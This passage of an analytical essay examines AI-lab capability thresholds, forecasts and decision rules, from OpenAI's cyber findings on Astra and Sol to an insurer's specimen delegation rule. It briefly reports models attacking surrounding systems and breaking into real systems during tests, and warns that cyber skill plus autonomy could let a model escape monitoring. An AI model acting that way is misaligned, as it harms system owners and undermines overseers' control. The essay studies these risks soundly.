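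OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the first Critical condition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the published examples cover only a few. In a contract, a lawyer could dispute what "many" means. For safeguards, a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed threshold. If OpenAI was too cautious, some security researchers lost time, but missing the threshold could have given criminals a very powerful tool. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to declare its own product dangerous, which makes the finding more credible, although a reputation for unusual power can also attract customers.

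When OpenAI released Astra two days later, it limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for defensive work. In tests of attempts to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI relied on further filters and monitoring to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

OpenAI also reported that Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, while Sol tried in 56 per cent of runs. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

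These events are difficult to reconcile with the framework's requirement that OpenAI "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework contains no such standard, although OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Meanwhile, smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI can answer that it did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September, by which time it considered the safeguards sufficient. But if the obligation to stop begins only with a formal finding, a developer can postpone it by taking longer to decide.

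OpenAI has since held back a model without announcing a new capability level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release.

### Measuring a doubling in the pace of progress

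Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to apply than a cyber threshold, because it concerns the speed of AI progress as well as what one model can do. Anthropic considers "dramatic acceleration" to have occurred if two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
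- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

"Double" means as much progress in one year as in two years at the baseline rate. If training computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, together they give a ninefold annual gain. Two years at that rate give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year.

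The first difficulty is choosing what to measure. Suppose the length of task that models can complete rises from one hour to four in the first year, and from four hours to 16 in the second. The yearly gain quadruples, from three hours to 12, but the growth rate stays the same. To double the rate, models would have to go from one hour to 16 in a single year. A measure that combines many test scores has no natural unit like hours, so two honest analysts could choose different scales and disagree about whether progress had doubled.

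Working out how much of a speed-up AI caused is harder still. If a company doubles its pace in a year when it also buys far more chips and hires more researchers, nobody can rerun the year without AI to compare. Experiments that randomly give some staff a newer model can measure how much faster they work, but Anthropic notes in its policy that twice the productivity does not necessarily mean twice the progress. For example, if coding takes up 40 per cent of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64 per cent of the original time. That makes the project about 1.6 times as fast, or less if the team then has to wait for computing power.

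Anthropic's September 2026 system card found that the threshold had not been met. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled does not contradict this. The estimate covers only well-defined tasks, and its plausible range, from 1.3 to 3 times, is too wide to show whether the pace has doubled. Even a confirmed doubling would not be enough without evidence about its cause.

In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but acknowledged that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

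Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, because the overall rate of progress would not necessarily accelerate. This is reasonable if the danger is runaway progress, but less reassuring if the danger is that people no longer understand research done mostly by machines. The threshold's other test, full replacement of Anthropic's researchers, might catch that case later.

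Anthropic probably can't measure this perfectly, but it could make its judgement easier to check. It could choose a measure of progress, publish the rate it would expect without AI's help, and say in advance how large a departure from that rate would meet the threshold. Outsiders could still dispute the forecast, but nobody could choose a convenient baseline after seeing the results.

### Who decides, and who can change the rule

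At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, if necessary without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The verdict on whether a model has reached a threshold depends partly on test scores, but also on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

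Some judgement is unavoidable, because a fixed pass mark could miss a dangerous model that did badly on one test. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. But the same discretion lets a company explain away an inconvenient score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, also objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

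At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also interprets the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of one of the company's risk assessments. Claude may well notice mistakes, but Anthropic would probably not call it an independent reviewer. Google DeepMind's framework, too, still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, according to the outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

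Developers can also change the consequence of crossing a threshold. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. It had also committed not to train models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced this policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations unilaterally (Anthropic, 2026).

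Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic must at least match their precautions. It may pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

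Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument, because the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. But it means that the promise to wait is weakest in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable.

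OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition somewhat limits a race to the bottom, although two companies could still lower their standards in turn.

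Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Not every revision weakened it. One of the 2026 changes gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold Anthropic to its mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Thresholds can also turn out to be too low. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without help, because it had concluded that this ability, at the level first considered, did not call for the next tier of safeguards.

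*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a check on such changes, arguing that developers should act on the commitments they would have made in 2020. It suggests that these would have included pausing if AI behaved deceptively. One weakness is that people in 2020 knew less about which behaviours were dangerous. Still, a company that raises a threshold just as its models reach it should have to explain what it has learned since it set the lower one.

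### Checks from outside

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to that of employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six researchers have company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk teams use, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built.

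Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Less trusted evaluators have fewer rights. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for instance, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank supervisors also have legal powers and do not need the bank's invitation. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous but cannot stop Anthropic from releasing it. Its independence still matters, because a reviewer who can criticise Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion is more useful than one who merely approves the report. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,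 METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers "highly capable" models and the company has removed important information from the public version. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. The requirement therefore depends partly on the company's own judgement about a doubling that is nearly impossible to measure. The trust can request a review even when the policy doesn't require one, and METR's new role goes beyond the policy's minimum.

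Anthropic commissions a review of its procedures about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its rules, not whether the results were safe. A mandatory audit that only compared a developer's conduct with its framework would have the same limitation, because a developer could pass by perfectly following a weak framework.

In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. That is late for an industry in which OpenAI went from its first model rated High for cyber capability to its first rated Critical in about seven months.

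Developers are trying to influence future AI laws. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His position gives him unusual knowledge of the risks and a large interest in the rules. Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, saying it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

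### Training compute and revenue as proxies

Legislators cannot run a cyber test on every model to find out which developers need supervision. Laws therefore often use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the ability that matters.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reducing serious risks. The developer can argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite exceeding the limit, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the limit as subject to these duties.

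The number of calculations used in training is fairly easy to check, because it is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and the training time. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. A developer knows these figures, and an auditor can compare them with electricity bills and records of rented computing.

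But training compute is only loosely related to ability. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, then two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about a ninth of the computation, and the new model would fall below the limit. A small model can gain abilities with little computation by training on a larger model's answers. A better harness can raise a model's scores without any further training, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A developer could also use a lot of computation inefficiently and still produce a mediocre model.

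California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses both training compute and revenue as proxies. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar revenue threshold.

Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and the limit spares small firms the cost of compliance. But the limit mainly identifies companies that can afford to comply, and a company's revenue indicates very little about how dangerous its models are. A well-funded startup could build a powerful model before it earned $500 million, and a research group could let anyone download one and earn nothing from it.

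These proxies work better for initial screening than for final decisions. A regulator can use compute to decide which models to test, then use capability tests to decide which safeguards each model needs. It would also need some way to cover a model that fell below the compute threshold but showed alarming capabilities, as the Commission can.

### What single thresholds miss

Capability thresholds can cover dangers that arrive before AGI, but each framework covers only the abilities that its developer thought to include.

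Anthropic's policy, for instance, has no separate cyber threshold. The company's models also broke into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios, and a model as good as Astra at finding flaws could matter a great deal even if it knew nothing about weapons. Anthropic does have a threshold for models that are trusted with sensitive systems and might sabotage them, and it tries to limit other misuse through separate policies. But neither the threshold nor those policies specify how good at hacking a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

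California and OpenAI also set different thresholds for the size of the harm. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's standard but not OpenAI's, which begins at thousands of casualties. OpenAI says it also addresses smaller harms, but outside this framework.

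The thresholds mostly leave out slow, widespread effects. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The gradual loss of millions of jobs could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still not qualify. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and argued that society had to deal with much of that problem. A labour ministry or an election authority would therefore learn little from a statement that no model had crossed a threshold.

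Abilities can also be more dangerous in combination. An attack may require a model to find a software flaw, deceive an employee and work for days without guidance. A model might be only moderately good at each, fall below every threshold, and still be able to complete the attack. OpenAI recognises part of this problem, warning in its framework that strong cyber skills combined with long-range autonomy could let a model escape the company's monitoring. But it treats autonomy as a research subject and has not set High or Critical levels for it.

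Tests of complete attacks catch some combinations of capabilities, because the model has to plan, write code and react to obstacles in the same exercise. OpenAI's second condition for Critical cyber ability is a test of this kind. Such tests are less likely to catch combinations that cross categories, such as breaking into a data centre and using the stolen computing power for self-improvement.

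## Turning a criterion into a decision rule

A developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities can respond to what the models already do. Many other organisations have to commit money earlier, based on a forecast. A ministry whose retraining programme takes four years will want to know when experts expect AGI, but the date they give will depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### How wording moves a forecast

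In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts ran its fourth survey since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It published the answers of 1,580 researchers in September 2026. Together, the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2098.

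The 56-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a 69-year gap in the previous round and could not explain it. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the question about tasks asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Both questions asked respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption", but some may have ignored this and given the date when employers would actually use the machines.

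The gap has existed since the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which researchers estimated that the full automation of labour was 122 years away. Even specialists can misread the survey questions, and a minister who reads only the headline date is unlikely to understand them better. In their review of AGI forecasts for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's instruction ruled out deployment as a requirement. They also describe the question about tasks in the words of an older survey, which asked about "most human professions".

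Even the form of the answer affects the forecast. In a 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the years by which an event would reach set probabilities, and the other half gave the probabilities that it would happen by set years. The first group gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 17 years, while the second group gave the same chance within 34 years.

The forecasting website Metaculus lists specific tests instead of using phrases such as "every task". Its question about the first "weakly general" AI system requires a single system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, these are a Turing test, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge of the world, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and a video game in which the system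 must explore 24 rooms. A second question, about the first "general" system, sets four harder tests that at least some people could pass. One is a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who try to expose the machine.

On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. A 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) shows November 2027 and June 2033. The forecast for the weaker system had moved nine months later, while the forecast for the stronger one had moved eight months earlier. News about AI progress would normally move both in the same direction, so the details of the tests probably explain part of the difference. For instance, the weaker question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, and a developer that trains on much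 of the internet may be unable to show that it complied. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Somebody also has to organise it. A forecaster may therefore give a late date because of these practical obstacles, even without doubting the technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher standard. For its expert panel, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median date of 2050 if that happened.

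| What has to happen | Who forecast it | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four fairly easy tests | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| One system passes four harder tests | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines can do every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
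| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The forecast in the fourth row is conditional, which is easy to miss. Half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so the panel gave roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, and its unconditional date for even odds would be later. The institute has had to correct a similar mistake of its own. It had reported a 23 per cent chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question for experts was what share of the panel would say that such progress had occurred. An expert could be sure that it would not occur and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to say that it had.

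### What better wording cannot fix

Wording explains only part of the disagreement. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among US adults, 39 per cent expected it, compared with 91 per cent of staff at Anthropic, where the survey originated. The staff know more about current models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. In an October 2026 survey reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 103 researchers received the same fairly loose definition of AGI, and 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed.

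Experts can also forecast badly when the question is precise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters have no resolved AGI predictions to check their accuracy against. Past predictions have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever people made them, although the evidence comes from a small dataset. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey placed the date for every task 18 years ahead, which fits the pattern, but those in the first survey placed it 45 years ahead, so these researchers have not simply been repeating the same interval.

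Sarma and colleagues also think Metaculus dates are probably too early as forecasts of AGI in a broader sense, because a question that somebody can settle has to be narrower than the concept. An organisation may therefore have to choose between a vague forecast of what it cares about and a clear forecast of something else.

### When a risk is high enough to act on

An organisation can decide whether to buy a precaution without knowing when AGI will arrive. Suppose the precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has a probability p of occurring. The expected loss is p × L, so an organisation that weighs only average costs should buy the precaution when:

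p > C ÷ L

A council makes this kind of decision when it grits the roads before a possible frost. If gritting is cheap compared with accidents, the council may be right to do it when the chance of frost is only 20 per cent, even though the grit turns out to be unnecessary four times in five.

Suppose a hospital group could spend $2 million on isolating its backup systems to prevent a $20 million loss from an AI-assisted attack. All figures here are illustrative. The group should buy the protection if the probability of the loss exceeds 10 per cent. Its planners estimate that probability by using forecasts that AGI will arrive within five years, which are 30 per cent under a loose definition and 5 per cent under a strict one. The expected loss is therefore $6 million under the loose definition and $1 million under the strict one, so the group would buy the protection only if it used the loose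 definition.

Whether the definition matters depends on the price of the precaution.

| Illustrative cost | Probability needed | With a 5% forecast | With a 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 2.5% | Buy | Buy |
| $2 million | 10% | Don't buy | Buy |
| $8 million | 40% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The planners have reason to argue about definitions only in the middle row. In that case, they should look for a forecast of the ability that would cause the loss, which here is breaking into the hospital's network. If they can't find one, they can estimate how likely it is that the loose definition describes the dangerous kind of system. If they put that chance above one in five and assign the remaining probability to the strict definition, the combined probability will exceed 10 per cent and they should buy.

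The hospital would also be wrong to rely on a median date. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50 per cent dates for every task and for every occupation were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. The 10 per cent dates were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart. An organisation that should act at 10 per cent needs the 10 per cent dates, but newspapers usually report the 50 per cent ones. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points instead of a median. Its reanalysis combines the two questions and gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range conveys the uncertainty much better than a single year, though it still leaves out the 10 per cent date.

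The formula also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If isolating the backups would prevent half the loss, the hospital should buy only when the probability exceeds 20 per cent. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint that decision-makers who learn an event has a 20 per cent chance still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

They recommend conditional forecasts instead. METR (2025) tried a version of this with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, what would follow from several hypothetical test results. The group was too small for its numbers to be reliable, but the hospital could use the design. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a damaging attack at 4 per cent if AI systems complete 30 per cent of a realistic break-in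 test, and at 12 per cent if they complete 60 per cent. If the hospital's threshold for acting is a 10 per cent chance of such an attack, it could make 60 per cent on that test its trigger. Its managers could then watch for that result without having to agree on a date.

Some losses justify acting at a lower probability than the formula gives. A hospital that would have to close after losing $20 million has reason to pay more than the average loss to avoid it, as people do when they insure their houses. But if the hospital could buy the same protection next year and faced little danger before then, it might be better off waiting for more evidence. How long it can safely wait depends on how long the protection takes to install.

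### How early to start

If preparation takes a year, the organisation has to begin a year before the danger arrives. It can use a measure such as METR's time horizon. Let H be the time horizon that causes concern, T the months of preparation and d the months in which time horizons double. Preparation should begin at:

Trigger = H ÷ 2^(T ÷ d)

Suppose an organisation is concerned about systems that can complete 40-hour tasks, and needs 12 months to prepare for them. If time horizons double every four months, they will double three times during the preparation, so the organisation should start when they reach 40 ÷ 8 = 5 hours. If they double every seven months, it can wait until they reach about 12 hours.

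People also lose time before preparation starts. Testers may need two months to measure a new model, and a board that meets four times a year may take another three to approve the money.

| Illustrative lead time | Trigger if horizons double every 4 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 14 hours | About 22 hours |
| 12 months | 5 hours | About 12 hours |
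| 12 months plus 5 months of delay | About 2 hours | About 7 hours |

The organisation will not know the doubling time in advance. If it chooses the 12-hour trigger and time horizons double every four months, it will finish about five months late. If it chooses the 5-hour trigger and they double every seven months, it will finish nine months early. When the two rates seem equally likely, the 5-hour trigger is better if a month of being late is more than about 1.75 times as bad as a month of being early. That is almost certainly true of protection against a serious attack, but it might not be true of a retraining programme that teaches skills employers don't yet want.

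The choice of measure can matter more than the doubling time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was already about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, so an organisation that adopted either trigger now would have to start preparing at once. Naam's estimate for real research tasks at OpenAI was about 16 minutes at 80 per cent success. Reaching 40 hours from 16 minutes would take more than seven doublings, or about 29 months at the faster rate. An organisation that needs reliable work on untidy tasks could therefore wait 17 months before starting a year of preparation. One that fears a single successful attack should use METR's 50 per cent measure, because an attacker can keep trying after a failure.

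A forecast date can serve as a trigger in the same way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A regulator that took those extrapolations seriously and needed two years to build up its staff would have had to start in mid-2026.

Sarma and colleagues suggest a more modest kind of trigger that prompts planners to reconsider their assumptions. One of their examples is AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI at least collaborates on over 90 per cent of the company's research and development, while Claude leads only 26 per cent. Depending on what "substantially" means, Anthropic either passed the threshold some time ago or is only about halfway there. This ambiguity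 does little harm when the trigger only leads to a review.

### When to hand over the work

Companies already delegate work to AI without asking whether it is AGI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software. Any company can work out from its own costs whether to do something similar.

Suppose a person handles a case for $40 and makes an error in 2 per cent of cases, while an AI system charges $2 and makes errors in 4 per cent. These figures are illustrative too. If an error costs E dollars, the average cost of a case is:

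Person: 40 + 0.02 × E

AI: 2 + 0.04 × E

The AI saves $38 a case but makes two more errors in every hundred cases. The costs are equal when 0.02 × E = 38, which gives E = $1,900. If an error costs less than that, the AI is cheaper overall, although it makes twice as many errors as the person.

An AI system therefore need not be "human-level" for delegation to make sense, and reaching that level does not make delegation safe. A better AI might make errors in 2 per cent of cases, as the person does, but its errors might look so plausible that nobody finds them for months. If the AI's errors cost $5,000 each and the person's $1,000, the AI costs $102 a case and the person $60. The AI might also make the same mistake in a thousand cases on the same morning, which a thousand employees are unlikely to do.

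A company can also have people check the AI's work. Suppose a check costs $10 a case and catches three-quarters of the errors.

| Illustrative cost of an error | Person alone | AI alone | AI with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | $22 | $17 |
| $1,900 | $78 | $78 | $31 |
| $5,000 | $140 | $202 | $62 |

Checking looks best in every row, but this depends on the checkers staying alert. If they caught only a quarter of the errors, checking would be the best option only when an error cost between $1,000 and $2,800. Above that, the company would do better to give the work back to people. A company should therefore measure what share of errors its checkers catch, for instance by planting some.

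An organisation should also be careful about asking staff how much time AI saves. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher. A manager who used the speed figure to calculate cost per case would probably overestimate the savings.

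### A specimen rule

An insurer could combine these calculations in a rule that doesn't mention AGI. If it received 1,000 small home insurance claims a week, with the costs and error rates above, and an error cost it $600 on average, each claim would cost $52 when handled by staff and $26 when handled by the software, including the cost of errors. The software would be cheaper as long as its error rate stayed below about 8.3 per cent. The figures in the rule are again illustrative.

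| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the software may settle home insurance claims under $1,000 without staff approval |
| Local test | The software decides 1,000 claims that an auditor draws at random from the past year, using the documents, tools and permissions it would have in daily work |
| Success bar | At most 60 errors in total, at most 10% errors in any main type of claim, and no error that breaks the law |
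| Certifier | The head of internal audit, relying on experienced staff who grade a mixture of human and software decisions without knowing which is which |
| Action | If the software passes, it settles these claims, and staff check 50 of them at random each week |
| Review date | Six months after approval, and before any change to the model, its instructions or its tools takes effect |
| Way back | Staff approval returns the next working day if the latest 200 checks contain more than 16 errors; the insurer keeps enough trained staff to make this possible |

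The limit of 60 errors allows for luck in the sample. A system with a true error rate of 8.3 per cent would make about 83 errors in 1,000 claims on average, and its chance of making 60 or fewer would be less than 1 per cent. A system with a true rate of 4 per cent would almost always pass. The ban on illegal decisions is harder to test. If the insurer finds no illegal decisions in 1,000 claims, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but that could still allow more than 150 illegal decisions a year across 52,000 claims. The insurer should therefore also program the software to block the illegal decisions it can foresee.

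Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a country's capacity to contest, certify and revise a technological threshold that somebody else wrote. The insurer has a similar capacity on a smaller scale. If its supplier announces that the software is now AGI, the insurer can still test it on the same 1,000 claims.

A supplier that knew the test claims could train its model on them, so the auditor should draw them only after the supplier has committed to a version. Staff could also affect the result, because a manager who wants the savings might grade leniently and a claims handler who fears for their job might grade harshly. Mixing human decisions in with the model's makes it harder to do either. Because the test uses last year's claims, it cannot show how customers will respond to the new system. Once fraudsters learn that nobody reads claims under $1,000, some will start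 to claim $990. The insurer therefore also needs the weekly checks and should watch for claims that bunch just below the limit.

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years, with scores bunched near the maximum. Saturation of a public benchmark would not change the insurer's rule, which uses the insurer's own test. That test could also become saturated, for instance if every product on the market made no errors in 1,000 claims. All of them would then be good enough for the original decision, and the insurer could choose on price. To raise the limit to $50,000, however, the insurer would need a larger test with harder claims, because an error would cost far more.

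When the supplier updates its model, the new version has to pass before it replaces the old one, because the approval covers only one version. A new model with fewer errors overall may still fail on claims that the old one handled well, which is why the bar includes each type of claim. At $42 a claim for the software and a human grader, one full test costs $42,000. If the supplier updated its model every month, testing would use up more than a third of the $1.35 million that the software saves in a year. The insurer could use a shorter test for minor updates, with more frequent checks in the first weeks. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the old version available until testing is complete. Otherwise staff will have to take over whenever the supplier withdraws a model.

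How easily a decision can be reversed also affects how strict the original criterion needs to be. If the insurer can undo a bad decision within a day, it risks only a few weeks of avoidable errors. The same test result would be much weaker grounds for going ahead if the insurer had dismissed its claims staff.

### When judgement works better than a fixed rule

No list of tests will cover everything that could go wrong. Lawyers have long debated how to handle this problem, and they distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In a 1992 article on the economics of the choice, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is when somebody works out the details. Lawmakers work out the details of a rule before people act, which makes the rule expensive to write, while courts work out the details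 of a standard afterwards, which makes each case expensive to decide. Rules are therefore better value when similar cases come up often.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $100,000 to write and $10 to apply, while a standard costs $10,000 to write and $1,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after about 91 cases. The insurer handles more cases than that on the first morning. OpenAI and Microsoft would have needed to decide only once whether AGI had arrived, so by this measure their plan to let a panel of experts decide was sensible. But Kaplow also counted the cost to people who have to guess how a standard will apply to them. Two companies that invest for years without knowing what a panel will decide bear that cost throughout.

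Fixed rules can also fail in cases that their drafters did not imagine. In 1927, after a train killed a driver at a level crossing, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who cannot be sure whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later the court heard the case of Pokora, a truck driver whose view was blocked by railway wagons. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out would have been useless and possibly dangerous, because a train could have arrived while Pokora was walking back to his truck. The court left it to a jury to decide whether he had been careful enough.

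A safety team that meets a new kind of AI failure is in a position like Pokora's. If it follows the written test, it may look in the wrong place, so someone has to be free to respond to what is actually happening. Judgement is most useful for rare decisions with serious consequences, especially if a fixed limit would encourage people to stay just within it. It is a poor choice when the person judging benefits from a particular answer, as a developer eager to release a model does.

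The insurer can combine the two by letting the head of internal audit suspend the software on any reasonable suspicion, even if every number is within its limit, but not approve software that has failed the test. With the figures above, an unnecessary week-long suspension costs the insurer about $26,000, a modest price for letting someone act on a problem that nobody thought to include in the test.
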